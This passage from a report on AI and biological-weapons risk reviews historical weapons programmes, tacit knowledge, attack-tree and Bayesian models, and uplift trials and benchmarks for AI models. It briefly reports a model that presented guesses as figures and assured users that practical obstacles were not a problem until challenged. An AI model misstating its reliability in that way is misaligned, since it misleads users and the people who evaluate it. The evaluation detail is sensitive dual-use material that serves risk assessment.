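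This judgment linked design to production. Parts often got small scratches in the factory, and throwing away every scratched part would have cost too much, so plant staff asked the designers which scratches mattered. In the late 1980s, designers at the Livermore laboratory handled 150 to 200 such requests a month for each weapon system. Designers were therefore still needed long after the "design stage" was supposedly over.

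People who had never done the work underestimated how much of it there was. The first plan for Los Alamos had room for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff.

Copying an existing weapon was not much quicker than inventing one. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, yet took four years to build its version, slightly longer than the original project. When the head of the Soviet design team asked for 70 people, officials questioned why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. Britain had sent more than twenty scientists to Los Alamos, and they wrote a manual from memory, but Britain still took five years to build its copy.

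Missing skill explains only part of these times. The Soviet Union also had to build an entire nuclear industry, and British ministries were slow to release skilled staff. But a country that had a description of the finished product clearly still had a great deal of work to do.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley made a similar argument about biology in a 2012 article, *Barriers to bioweapons*, and a 2014 book of the same name. The book compares the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African programmes with Aum's. It attributes their results to internal factors, such as management and the organisation of work, and to external ones, such as money, foreign help and political priority.

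The Soviet programme had money and good scientists, but it divided them among distant sites and rival authorities. Secrecy and fear made this worse, and some staff falsified results. The reviewers in Eden and colleagues recount that Iraq's regime replaced professional scientists with party loyalists. Secrecy gives leaders a reason to prefer loyalty, because a competent outsider might talk. It also keeps staff from knowing who else works on the programme, so someone stuck at one stage may never find the colleague who could help.

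Kathleen Vogel, a scholar of science and technology, applied the same criticism to the people assessing the threat in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013). She examined Soviet anthrax weapons development, the supposed Iraqi mobile weapons laboratories and two experiments in synthetic genomics. She found that social factors in laboratories, organisations and politics had shaped American assessments since the 1990s. Analysts tended to overemphasise technical factors and neglect the conditions in which people had to use the technology.

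On the Hear This Idea podcast, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley described another of Vogel's studies, on the laboratory synthesis of a virus. Much of that work depended on one technique that universities teach routinely. A visiting researcher learned it over about a year in the New York laboratory and succeeded there, but could not repeat his success at home in Belgium. The scientists suspected a difference in local conditions. So someone who has learned a skill at one site may not be able to use it successfully at another, let alone at another stage.

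*Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a case study of a former production facility in Kazakhstan, likewise concludes that weapons work takes more than money, recipes and equipment. This affects policy on former weapons scientists. After the Soviet Union collapsed, foreign governments paid them to stay where they were so that they wouldn't sell their skills to other countries. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley at first agreed with this policy, but later concluded that it worked where the skills belonged to individuals, while in other facilities it kept together the teams whose shared knowledge was most dangerous.

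### How strong is this evidence?

The historical cases show that skill and management matter, but not that a lack of them will always stop a determined group. In Eden and colleagues, the political scientist Jacques Hymans objects that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book never defines success. A programme can fail to give an army a reliable weapon and still be able to kill many people. Hymans thinks an accidental anthrax release from a Soviet facility in 1979 might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had blown towards the town. He also notes that South Africa's programme, which the book treats as a failure, supplied the assassination weapons it was mainly set up to develop.

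Hymans also asks how such a badly organised Soviet programme achieved anything. Perhaps its size and fragmentation, which the book counts as obstacles, protected scientists from interference by Moscow. Iraq's scientists, in a much smaller programme, had no such protection. With so few programmes to compare, it is hard to tell whether fragmentation helped or hurt.

The nuclear evidence has limits too. The first tests by countries other than the United States all seem to have succeeded, which MacKenzie and Spinardi admit counts against a strong version of their thesis. Livermore's first two tests failed even though its staff could read Los Alamos's records, but the new laboratory had deliberately tried something different. Some of the designers who stressed their own judgment were arguing against a ban on nuclear tests. The designers also worked mostly on advanced weapons, which leave less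 room for error than basic ones.

Dennis is more cautious in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013), an article for a CIA journal. A programme that lacks tacit knowledge will probably fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but it won't necessarily stop. The need for tacit knowledge can also shrink. Laboratories once depended on a technician with "golden hands" to copy DNA by PCR, and now they buy a machine. Dennis's article and the interviews with former weapons scientists agree that the time a stage takes depends heavily on who is doing it, where, and with whose help.

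### Why so few people start

Stage models usually take intent for granted, so they can't explain why most people who could make a weapon never try. Olvera, in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, interviewed biosecurity professionals about why attacks are so rare. Biological weapons are hard to make, and they suit few purposes because an attacker can't easily time or aim a spreading disease or protect their own side from it.

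The rarity of attacks doesn't show whether ability or motive is the main barrier. Olvera counts one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001. She also asked two experts how many Americans have the resources to misuse viral genomes. Their answers ranged from tens of thousands to fewer than a hundred, because they disagreed about how hard one laboratory step is and whether colleagues would notice someone working at night.

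If the high estimate is right, tens of thousands of people could already misuse this technology and almost none want to, so making a few thousand more people capable might change little. If the low estimate is right, only several dozen people are capable, and the fact that they haven't attacked is weak evidence of what a much larger group would do. In both cases, a stage model gives someone who tries the same chance of success.

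Attackers also compare weapons, and a simpler one usually serves them better. Philip Egert, another reviewer in Eden and colleagues, asks why the Islamic State would have spent years on an uncertain biological weapon when it controlled Iraq's Mosul Dam in 2014. Destroying the dam would have been quicker and could have killed far more people. He wants any assessment of terrorists to include the trade-offs they make between time, resources and publicity.

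This comparison matters for AI because the same tools may also help with simpler weapons. Suppose an attacker expects a biological plot to have a 2% chance of killing 1,000 people, and a conventional one to have a 50% chance of killing 50. The conventional plot has the higher expected toll, 25 deaths against 20. If AI raised the biological plot's chance to 3%, its expected toll would rise to 30 and the attacker would switch. If AI also raised the conventional plot's chance to 70%, the attacker would not switch, because the conventional toll would rise to 35. Olvera argues that AI has so far made several kinds of attack easier without much changing the choice between them. Her argument is weaker for someone who wants indiscriminate harm, since a disease that nobody can aim might be what that person wants.

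Public warnings can create interest in biological weapons. The reviewers quote al-Qaeda's deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, who said that his enemies had drawn the group's attention to these weapons by repeatedly saying how easy they were to make. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley therefore wants governments to explain how hard the work is. Alexander Montgomery, a political scientist, suggests in the same roundtable that it might be better to let such groups waste their time. That would be risky if the obstacles are shrinking, because nobody would know in advance which group would succeed first.

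### The case for a simple checklist

Defenders of simple chains can accept most of this criticism and still use the chains as checklists. A checklist is meant to make people consider every task, including those they would rather skip, and to show where a plan or a defence has a gap. It can do this without describing how any past programme unfolded, just as a pilot's checklist is useful even though it leaves out most of what happens on a flight.

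Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's own interviews support this defence. She asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon, and he said it would be easy. She then asked him to go through the work stage by stage. At each stage he thought of something else the group would have to know, buy or find a specialist for, and in the end he admitted that it wasn't so simple. She told Hear This Idea that former American scientists changed their minds in the same way. In these interviews, going through a simple sequence of stages corrected the impression that weapons are easy to make, an impression critics often blame on stage models.

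But a checklist only helps find gaps in the items it lists. Iraq and Libya both obtained centrifuges for enriching uranium, and outsiders took this as a sign that the two countries could produce weapons material. Some of the equipment was still in its crates because nobody knew how to use it. A checklist that covered equipment but not people would have given the wrong answer. Adding questions about skills, management and motive would fix much of this without making the list hard to use.

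The defence covers a chain used as a list, but not one used as a schedule or a calculation.

### Trees, graphs and networks

Analysts who want to make calculations can use other models. Each corrects a different flaw in the stage model but usually needs more data.

| Model | What it adds to a chain | What it still leaves out | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack tree | Alternative routes and optional steps | Loops and shared causes | A list of routes, with a cost or chance for each basic step |
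| Causal graph | Shared causes, such as management, and the effects of intervening | Loops, unless the analyst draws each period separately | Evidence or argument about what causes what |
| Bayesian network | Probabilities that change with new evidence | Loops, with the same exception | A probability for every combination of causes |

An attack tree starts with the attacker's goal at the top and splits it into smaller tasks, joined by AND-gates and OR-gates. The security specialist Bruce Schneier popularised the method in 1999. The analyst can use costs as well as probabilities, adding the costs at an AND-gate and taking the lowest at an OR-gate. If a plot needs one task that costs 4 and another that costs either 5 or 8, depending on the route, the lowest total cost is 9. Blocking the cheaper route raises the total to 12 but doesn't stop the attack.

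A tree can also handle the choice of agent if each agent has its own branch, with its own figures for production and delivery. In the earlier example, the branches for X and Y would each give a 0.08 chance, and no branch would represent the imaginary agent with a 0.64 chance. But the tree soon becomes large, as the DHS event tree did.

Trees have no natural place for a factor that affects every branch, such as bad management. A causal graph can include one naturally because it represents each factor as a point and draws an arrow from each cause to its effect. The interviewer for Hear This Idea asked whether past programmes failed because they were secret or because dictators and cults tend to be poor managers, and such a graph can clarify that question.

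Suppose 80% of open programmes are well managed but only 20% of secret ones are, and that well-managed programmes succeed 60% of the time and badly managed ones 10%. Open programmes then succeed 50% of the time and secret ones 20%. These figures fit two causal explanations. If secrecy causes the bad management, a treaty that makes a programme secret cuts its chance of success from 50% to 20%. If a certain kind of government causes both the secrecy and the bad management, the treaty doesn't change that chance.

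Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gives good reasons to think that secrecy causes some of the damage, but the Manhattan Project shows that a secret programme can still be well managed, at least when its government protects it.

A Bayesian network adds numbers to a graph of this kind. Each factor gets a table of probabilities that depends on its direct causes, called its parents, and the network multiplies them:

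P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

When an analyst learns something new, such as the departure of a programme's best scientists, the network updates the chances at every stage that depends on them. To include loops, the analyst has to copy the network for each month or year and estimate how a failure in one period changes the choices in the next.

The tables grow quickly as factors are added. Egert counts eight factors in Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's framework, three internal and five external. Even if each factor could only be good or bad, there would be 2⁸ = 256 combinations, while Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book covers five programmes. Experts would have to guess almost all the figures, much as they did for the DHS event tree. In Eden and colleagues, Montgomery suggested the more modest step of comparing every programme on every factor in a table. This would show which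 combinations nobody has yet observed, but it wouldn't give probabilities.

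## How much does AI help with planning and design?

People with a current AI model write better plans for a biological weapon than people with only the internet. But non-specialists' plans still contain mistakes that would make them fail, and most experts who have tried the models say they save time but rarely produce new ideas. Most of the detailed evidence is about biology and comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models.

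### The first trials

In 2023, the research organisation RAND had about a dozen teams of three people act as terrorists planning a large biological attack. Some teams could use an AI chatbot and the internet, and others only the internet. Each person could spend up to 80 hours on the task over seven weeks, and experts then judged how workable the plans were. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports no statistically significant difference in workability between the two groups' plans.

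*Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (Patwardhan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the OpenAI trial that Walsh used for his risk calculation. The trial had 100 participants, half with doctorates in biology and laboratory experience and half students who had taken at least one university biology course. With access to GPT-4, the experts' written answers scored an average of 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a 10-point scale and the students' answers 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

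Such results can't rule out a modest effect. OpenAI compared about 25 experts who had the chatbot with about 25 who didn't. If scores typically varied by 2 points from one expert to the next, a trial of that size would reliably detect only differences of about 1.6 points or more, and would usually miss a real gain of 0.88.

*Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (Esvelt, 2025) examined whether AI helps people recognise a new threat. Shortly before scientists published a report on the danger of a hypothetical engineered bacterium, biologists with graduate training tried to predict what would happen if someone released it. The ten who used Claude Sonnet 3.5 were not significantly more accurate than those who relied on web search.

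These studies are now mainly of historical interest, because they tested models from 2023 and 2024.

### Two days to write a plan

The first clear sign that AI helps with planning came in 2025. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. ("Acquiring" here covers the route to a weapon, not just buying materials.) The control group had only the internet, while the others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Biodefence experts graded the plans on the key steps.

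In tests reported in Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, plans written with Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on average, and plans written with only the internet scored 25%. Anthropic calculated the uplift as 2.53 times. This ratio depends heavily on the control group's score. If the internet-only plans had averaged 50%, even a perfect plan would have shown an uplift of only 2 times. The gain looks smaller when measured by points lost, which fell from 75 to 37, or by about half.

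A score of 63% also doesn't mean a 63% chance of success. The plans written with Claude had substantially fewer critical failures, but every plan still had some. By the product rule, a plan with even one critical failure has no chance of working as written, however good the rest is. A real attacker might notice and correct the failure or might never find it, and a written trial can't show which.

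Anthropic attributes the change since the 2023 experiment to better models. They probably explain most of it, but the shorter deadline may also have mattered. Slow searching is less of a problem for a team with seven weeks than for a person with two days, so a short trial favours whoever has the faster tool. The result is good evidence that Claude speeds up planning, but weaker evidence that it lets people write plans they could never have written without it.

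### Counting fatal errors

Anthropic's later trials used a narrower task. Biologists with PhDs but no background in weapons or biodefence had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for making a virus that is hard to work with but already described in published research. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The Claude Mythos Preview system card, published in April 2026, reports the results for three models.

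If f is the average number of critical failures, and all 18 are equally likely and independent, the chance that a protocol has none is

(1 − f/18)¹⁸

The last column of the table uses this formula as an illustration.

| Who wrote the protocol | Number of protocols | Average critical failures | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 | 0.1% |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 | 0.03% |
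| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 | 0.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 | 1.1% |
| Anthropic's mark for "notable" ability | – | below 1.8 | above 15% |

Nobody produced a complete protocol. The best protocols written with Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 each had two critical failures. The Mythos Preview group still did significantly better than a control group of six people who had only the internet.

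The newer Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5, which shows how noisy results from groups of ten are. The Opus 4.5 group could also spread its 16 hours over four days, while the later groups had three.

A small fall in the average number of errors can matter a great deal when every step has to work. In the illustration, the drop of about a third, from 6.6 failures to 4.3, makes a flawless protocol 27 times as likely. The true figures could be quite different because real mistakes tend to cluster, since someone who misunderstands one step will probably misunderstand related ones.

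Mythos Preview wrote protocols about as well alone as with a biologist. The five it wrote alone ranked between the middle and the top fifth of those that biologists wrote with its help. It had more tools when working alone, which may explain part of this result, but the biologists don't seem to have added much to what the model could write.

Someone with a perfect protocol would still have to do the laboratory work. Anthropic stresses that there is a significant gap between writing this protocol and carrying it out, because the procedure is difficult even for experts.

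### Ideas and judgement

Planning also means deciding what to make and how to use it. In another trial, ten biologists with similar backgrounds had up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview to write a detailed plan for a catastrophic biological agent. Outside experts found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model's help and likely to succeed. In some cases, a participant proposed an unworkable idea and the model elaborated on it without questioning the premise. Specialists, by contrast, could consistently devise largely feasible scenarios. The model seems to help more when its user can already judge which ideas are sound.

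More than a dozen experts also rated Mythos Preview's help with the whole process, from the first idea to dissemination, on a scale from 0 (no more help than a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time, and nobody gave it a 4. The experts praised its ability to condense weeks of reading across several fields into one session, but found that it tended to suggest complicated methods when simple ones would work better.

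Several experts thought the model helped users most with subjects they knew least about. One warned that this could be partly an illusion, because people are bad at spotting errors outside their own field. The system card for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, supports that warning. Anthropic reports that this later model made calculation errors of about a factor of ten, presented guesses as figures, and assured users that practical obstacles were not a problem until someone challenged it. Users who knew how to challenge it were more likely to catch such errors.

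The Mythos 5.1 tests also gave the best evidence that AI can make up for a lack of specialist knowledge. Five biologists, working with people skilled in using AI models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the five teams included plant disease specialists. Those teams' plans scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which teams had specialists, and the best team without one beat a specialist team on every measure. Five teams is a tiny sample, and all the biologists had doctorates, so the result is weak evidence of how novices would do.

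Evidence on chemical weapons is even thinner. Of the three chemistry experts who rated Mythos 5.1, two gave it a 3, meaning comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a 0. The median is 3, but it would have been 0 if either of the first two had given a 0 instead. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* criticises Anthropic's overall finding on the model for relying on few experts and lacking a third-party assessment.

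Anthropic has become less confident that its models give little help to capable groups. In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet help well-resourced actors make novel weapons. In June, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift" well-resourced actors. It still concluded that the model fell short of its threshold for novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. In July, Anthropic treated Opus 5 as able to help with known weapons but not with novel ones.

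Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, continued the trend, according to system card results quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Teams had 16 hours to write a report on a scenario involving either rare earths or viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports written with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work.

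Saving 13 working days would barely shorten a project that takes years, especially if planning isn't what holds the project up. It could matter more to someone who would otherwise have given up while reading the literature. But that person would still need a workable plan, and the feasibility scores suggest that the reports were far from providing one.

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 does not cross Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, but doubts that this kind of testing would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the public gets Fable, which is the same underlying model as Mythos with stronger biology and cyber security safeguards.

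### Why the five-stage questions stopped being useful

OpenAI wrote a set of long-form questions covering all five of its stages, from ideation to release. It worked with Gryphon Scientific, a company with experience of dangerous biological agents in national security work, and used another AI model to mark the answers. By August 2025, every model that OpenAI tested, including three from other developers that anyone could download, seemed able to bring together relevant information on all five stages.

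A test is saturated when models score so highly that it no longer distinguishes between strong models. Written questions about the stages saturate quickly because many of the answers are in published research, which models are trained on and can search during the test. The marking guide also has a fixed maximum score, so a model gets no credit for knowledge beyond what the guide covers.

Anthropic has dropped tests that Opus 4.5 had already saturated, and some of those it kept are nearly saturated too. On two long virology tasks, Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and 0.94 out of 1, and the later Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. The lower second score isn't evidence that Mythos 5.1 knows less about virology, because both models scored above 0.80, the level Anthropic considers notable, and the test provides little further information above that level.

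A saturated test can still help identify weak models, because a model that can't explain how a stage works probably can't guide a novice through it. A high score shows only that missing information is no longer much of an obstacle. For example, the OpenAI models that could answer questions on every stage all scored below 36.4%, the level of a strong human expert, on finding mistakes in unpublished laboratory protocols.

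A correct answer about dissemination shows that the model can provide relevant information, but not that the user has an agent to disseminate, can follow the advice or would notice if it was wrong.

Written help can raise the chance of success even at the later, physical stages. Suppose an actor must complete three such stages, and at each has a 50% chance of finding the right information and, with it, a 5% chance of doing the work successfully. The chance of success is then 2.5% per stage and one in 64,000 for all three. If AI makes finding the information certain and changes nothing else, the overall chance rises eightfold, to one in 8,000. A written test can measure the chance of finding the information, but the result depends just as much on the chance of doing the work, which only laboratory trials can measure.

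Uplift also depends on what the actor could have used instead. Anthropic measures it against the tools of 2023, when AI models were much weaker. When OpenAI considered releasing gpt-oss-120b for anyone to download, it compared the model with existing open models and found that on most tests at least one of them performed nearly as well. A new model could therefore give large uplift by Anthropic's standard and almost none by OpenAI's. Anthropic's comparison is better for tracking how much AI as a whole has changed the risk, and OpenAI's is better for judging what one more release would add.

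### Do biological design tools help?

Biological design tools can help with work that goes beyond published research, but they are useful mainly to an actor who wants to alter an agent.

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* concludes that ESM3 could make four of seven steps easier. This is a subjective judgement, and the paper acknowledges the uncertainty by using three terms ("likely", "realistic possibility" and "unlikely") from a scale that British intelligence analysts use.

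The grades describe how plausible it is that ESM3 makes a step easier, not how much easier, so "four of seven steps" is compatible with very different overall effects. If ESM3 raised the chance of success by a tenth at each of four steps, the overall chance would rise by 46%, while tripling the chance at each step would multiply the overall chance by 81.

The paper also disagrees with *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, which it describes as claiming that a tool must affect the whole chain to add meaningfully to the risk. By the product rule, this is too strict, because help with one step can raise the overall risk, although the increase may be negligible if another step remains almost impossible. The ESM3 paper can't show whether any step remains that hard, because it combines the main practical obstacles into a single step.

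A user also needs to know enough biology to give ESM3 a sensible task and interpret the result. The paper suggests that a chatbot stripped of its safeguards could provide some of that knowledge. General models can already operate specialised design tools for legitimate research. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* says that using design tools usually takes computational experts days or weeks, and that Claude can make this work more efficient for both experts and non-experts. Testing the designs in a laboratory still takes weeks.

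General models are also becoming good at design themselves. Anthropic and the gene therapy company Dyno Therapeutics gave Claude models a harmless task that Dyno had previously set for 57 skilled people. Each model had to use a small set of measurements to predict how well other RNA sequences would perform, and then propose better ones. Mythos Preview's average scores were in the top quarter of the human scores for both prediction and design. Mythos 5.1 beat the best human at prediction in one of its eight attempts. Anthropic calls the test an early, "necessary but insufficient" indicator of the ability to design new sequences. The people spent no more than three hours on the task, so it shows little about design projects that last for months.

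### Testing linked steps

Most tests score abilities separately and don't show whether a model could complete several steps in a row. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) proposes choosing tasks that correspond to successive steps on one pathway, so that the scores together give some evidence about the whole pathway. Its three tasks, all of which an AI agent can do on a computer, cover only part of the pathway.

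The human baseline came from biologists who could program and had doctorates or equivalent experience. They had up to five hours for each task and spent 175 hours in total. Their average scores on the three tasks were 0.33, 0.22 and 0.20 out of 1. Eight AI models did the same tasks, and every model that gave usable answers to a task beat the median expert on it. The best model averages were 1.00, 0.78 and 1.00. The models did worst on the second task, which has no published method to follow. This fits the experts' view that Claude is stronger on established knowledge than on new ideas.

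Multiplying the scores for each task does not give the chance of completing the whole chain. One model scored 0.94, 0.78 and 1.00, which multiply to 0.73, while the experts' averages multiply to about 0.015. These scores include partial credit, so 0.78 does not mean that 78% of attempts succeeded. Liu and colleagues also tested each task separately, whereas a model that had to continue from its own earlier work would carry its mistakes forward. A proper test of the chain would start each step with the output of the previous one and count only complete successes.

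The gap between people and models is probably also exaggerated. Some of the biologists lost marks for programming errors, but in their normal work they would have used specialised design software instead of writing code. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and would like future comparisons to let experts use their usual tools.

Some models refused one or more of the tasks. Three refused every version of the second task, although its wording hid the purpose. Refusal matters more in a linked test than in a set of separate questions, because one refusal can stop an attacker unless they can do the step without AI or switch to another model.

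Automatic marking can reject approaches that might be valid and accept designs that would do nothing. AI companies already use the three tasks to test new models, but Anthropic plans to drop the second because it doubts that a high score means the design would work in reality. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* likewise found the evidence on biological risk too thin to support a numerical limit.

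## How much does AI help with materials, production and delivery?

In the largest public trial of laboratory work, novices with mid-2025 AI models were no more likely to finish a set of harmless virology tasks than novices with only the internet. Some researchers think this is because people still lack hands-on skill and access to controlled materials, while others blame errors that newer models no longer make. Almost no public tests have measured how much AI helps with formulation or delivery.

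### Can written advice replace practice?

Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* sets out the sceptical view. AI helps a great deal if the hard part of making a biological weapon is finding information, but less, at least for now, if it is carrying out physical procedures that depend on feel, judgement and years of practice. The interviews with former weapons scientists support this view. Materials are a separate obstacle, because a chatbot can describe a restricted item but can't supply it. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* points out that no harm can occur until someone has physically tested and released an agent.

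Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier creates a false sense of security. By their definition, know-how is no longer tacit once someone can put it into words, so they break technical work into smaller abilities and ask whether a model can describe each one. After conversations with three models from 2024, they judged that all three gave accurate guidance on recovering a known virus.

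Brent and McKelvey's main historical example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian far-right terrorist who built a bomb in 2011. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a blog post about their paper, Breivik had no real scientific training. He learned from online sources and repeatedly had to solve problems that his instructions didn't cover. They consider his work more complex than the laboratory handling of animal viruses.

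The example shows that a determined person can learn difficult practical work alone, but not how often such people succeed, because nobody has counted those who tried and gave up. Breivik also worked with chemicals, which Aum Shinrikyo found much easier than living cells. He did it without AI, so if his case shows that the skill barrier is low, it was already low when people had only the internet. That makes the danger greater but leaves less for AI to add. The conversations with the three models are more direct evidence about AI, but they tested the instructions, not whether a novice could follow them.

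In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak object to treating tacit knowledge as one thing and estimate how long different laboratory skills take to learn. They write for SecureBio, the group behind one of the virology tests that OpenAI uses.

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
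| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that the skills at the bottom of the table are real barriers for novices, but they believe the simplest routes to misuse need only basic skills, which many people have. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022, and some 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a competition in engineering biological systems. But most of those people had teachers and a working laboratory, so the figures are weaker evidence of what someone could do alone.

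Both sides think expert judgement takes years to acquire, but they disagree about whether an attacker would need it. Historical programmes can't settle this, because most were meant to produce a reliable military weapon and an attacker might accept much less.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The research group Active Site directly tested part of this question in the summer of 2025. Earlier hands-on studies had been small pilots or brief. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes the trial. Its 153 participants were mostly undergraduates and had at most two weeks of experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, had no safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous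 requests.

Participants had 39 sessions of four hours each. They received safety training and a four-hour introduction to using AI, but no laboratory instruction. Staff gave them goals but no procedures, and left them to work out which supplies to use. The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, keeping cells alive, assembling DNA, producing a harmless stand-in virus and measuring RNA. The middle three modelled the core work of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

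Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI making success anywhere from much less likely to more than twice as likely.

AI seemed to help most with growing cells. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier on average. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the success rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. This second comparison is less reliable because excluding people who dropped out can introduce differences between randomly assigned groups.

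After seeing how few people finished, Hong and colleagues chose to combine the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, so its members tended to get further even when they didn't finish.

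The low completion rates made it harder for the trial to detect an effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial was good evidence against a huge effect from these models, but it could easily have missed a moderate one.

The trial still led several people to lower their estimates of the current risk somewhat, according to METR (2026), a post by one of the trial's authors. Before the results came out, biology experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) had expected, on average, that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. But the trial also counts against the sceptics, because more than half of the internet group managed to grow cells. The designers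 had expected this to be hard without a teacher, since it depends on sterile technique and on judging cells by eye.

Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. A video can show a movement that is hard to describe in text. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. People in that group who used AI more did no better at growing cells. Between weeks two and eight, people with AI came to find it less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

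### Bad hands or bad advice?

The AI group did worse at only one tracked step, the final one in assembling DNA. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went through the participants' conversations and notebooks to find out what had gone wrong. Part of the assembly task needed no manual skill, because participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA on a computer.

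The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as making the right choice. Only 12 of them went on to finish the task, which suggested that most had failed at the bench. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, some right and some wrong, and had then used the wrong ones. Following all 77 people through the task gives a chain of conditional success rates:

- 60 of the 77 requested any materials (78%).
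- 33 of those 60 used the right pieces in their last attempt (55%).
- 29 of those 33 also used a suitable method (88%).
- 12 of those 29 finished the task (41%).

The four rates multiply to 16%, or 12 out of 77. On the first reading, about 21% of the people who reached the bench properly prepared succeeded, compared with 41% on the second. If better advice had prepared all 60 people properly and the same 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have finished. That estimate may be too high, because those who made the right choices were probably more capable than the rest.

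Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that wrong advice from the models explains part of the low uplift. They also found that the 2025 models gave poor answers to badly written questions, and that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. A trial with current models could therefore find more uplift, though not necessarily a large amount, since 17 of the 29 well-prepared people still failed at the lab work. Even so, hands-on work looks like less of a barrier than it did in the original results.

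The age of the models matters to anyone using the trial's results today. Participants did most of the work with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 became available only in the last weeks. Four new leading models came out during the trial. METR's post proposes running a new trial about every six months, with cheaper written tests in between. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and according to the post, skilled staff are a bigger constraint than money.

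The trial also tested only novices. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, people with basic university training in biology may gain more, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. A trial of trained people would be harder to run, but without one, any estimate of how much AI helps a more plausible attacker is a guess.

### What a troubleshooting score measures

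Results on written tests are very different. In the Virology Capabilities Test, test takers read about laboratory experiments, often with an image, and say what went wrong or what to do next. The test excludes explicitly hazardous material. Virologists score only about 22%, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* gives 21.1% for the questions that don't need images.

*Biological weapons development*, on the tracking site TakeOverBench, lists a score of 48% for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025. SecureBio has since tested a pre-release model that beat every other model it had tried. According to METR's post, o3 had already outperformed 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialities. The novices in Active Site's trial had access to o3, but almost none finished.

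The scoring exaggerates the gap between people and models. Many questions have several correct options, and an answer counts only if it includes all of them and nothing else. On a question with five statements to judge, someone who is right about each one 74% of the time, independently, gets the whole question right 22% of the time (0.74⁵). Raising accuracy on each statement to 86% more than doubles that score, to 47%.

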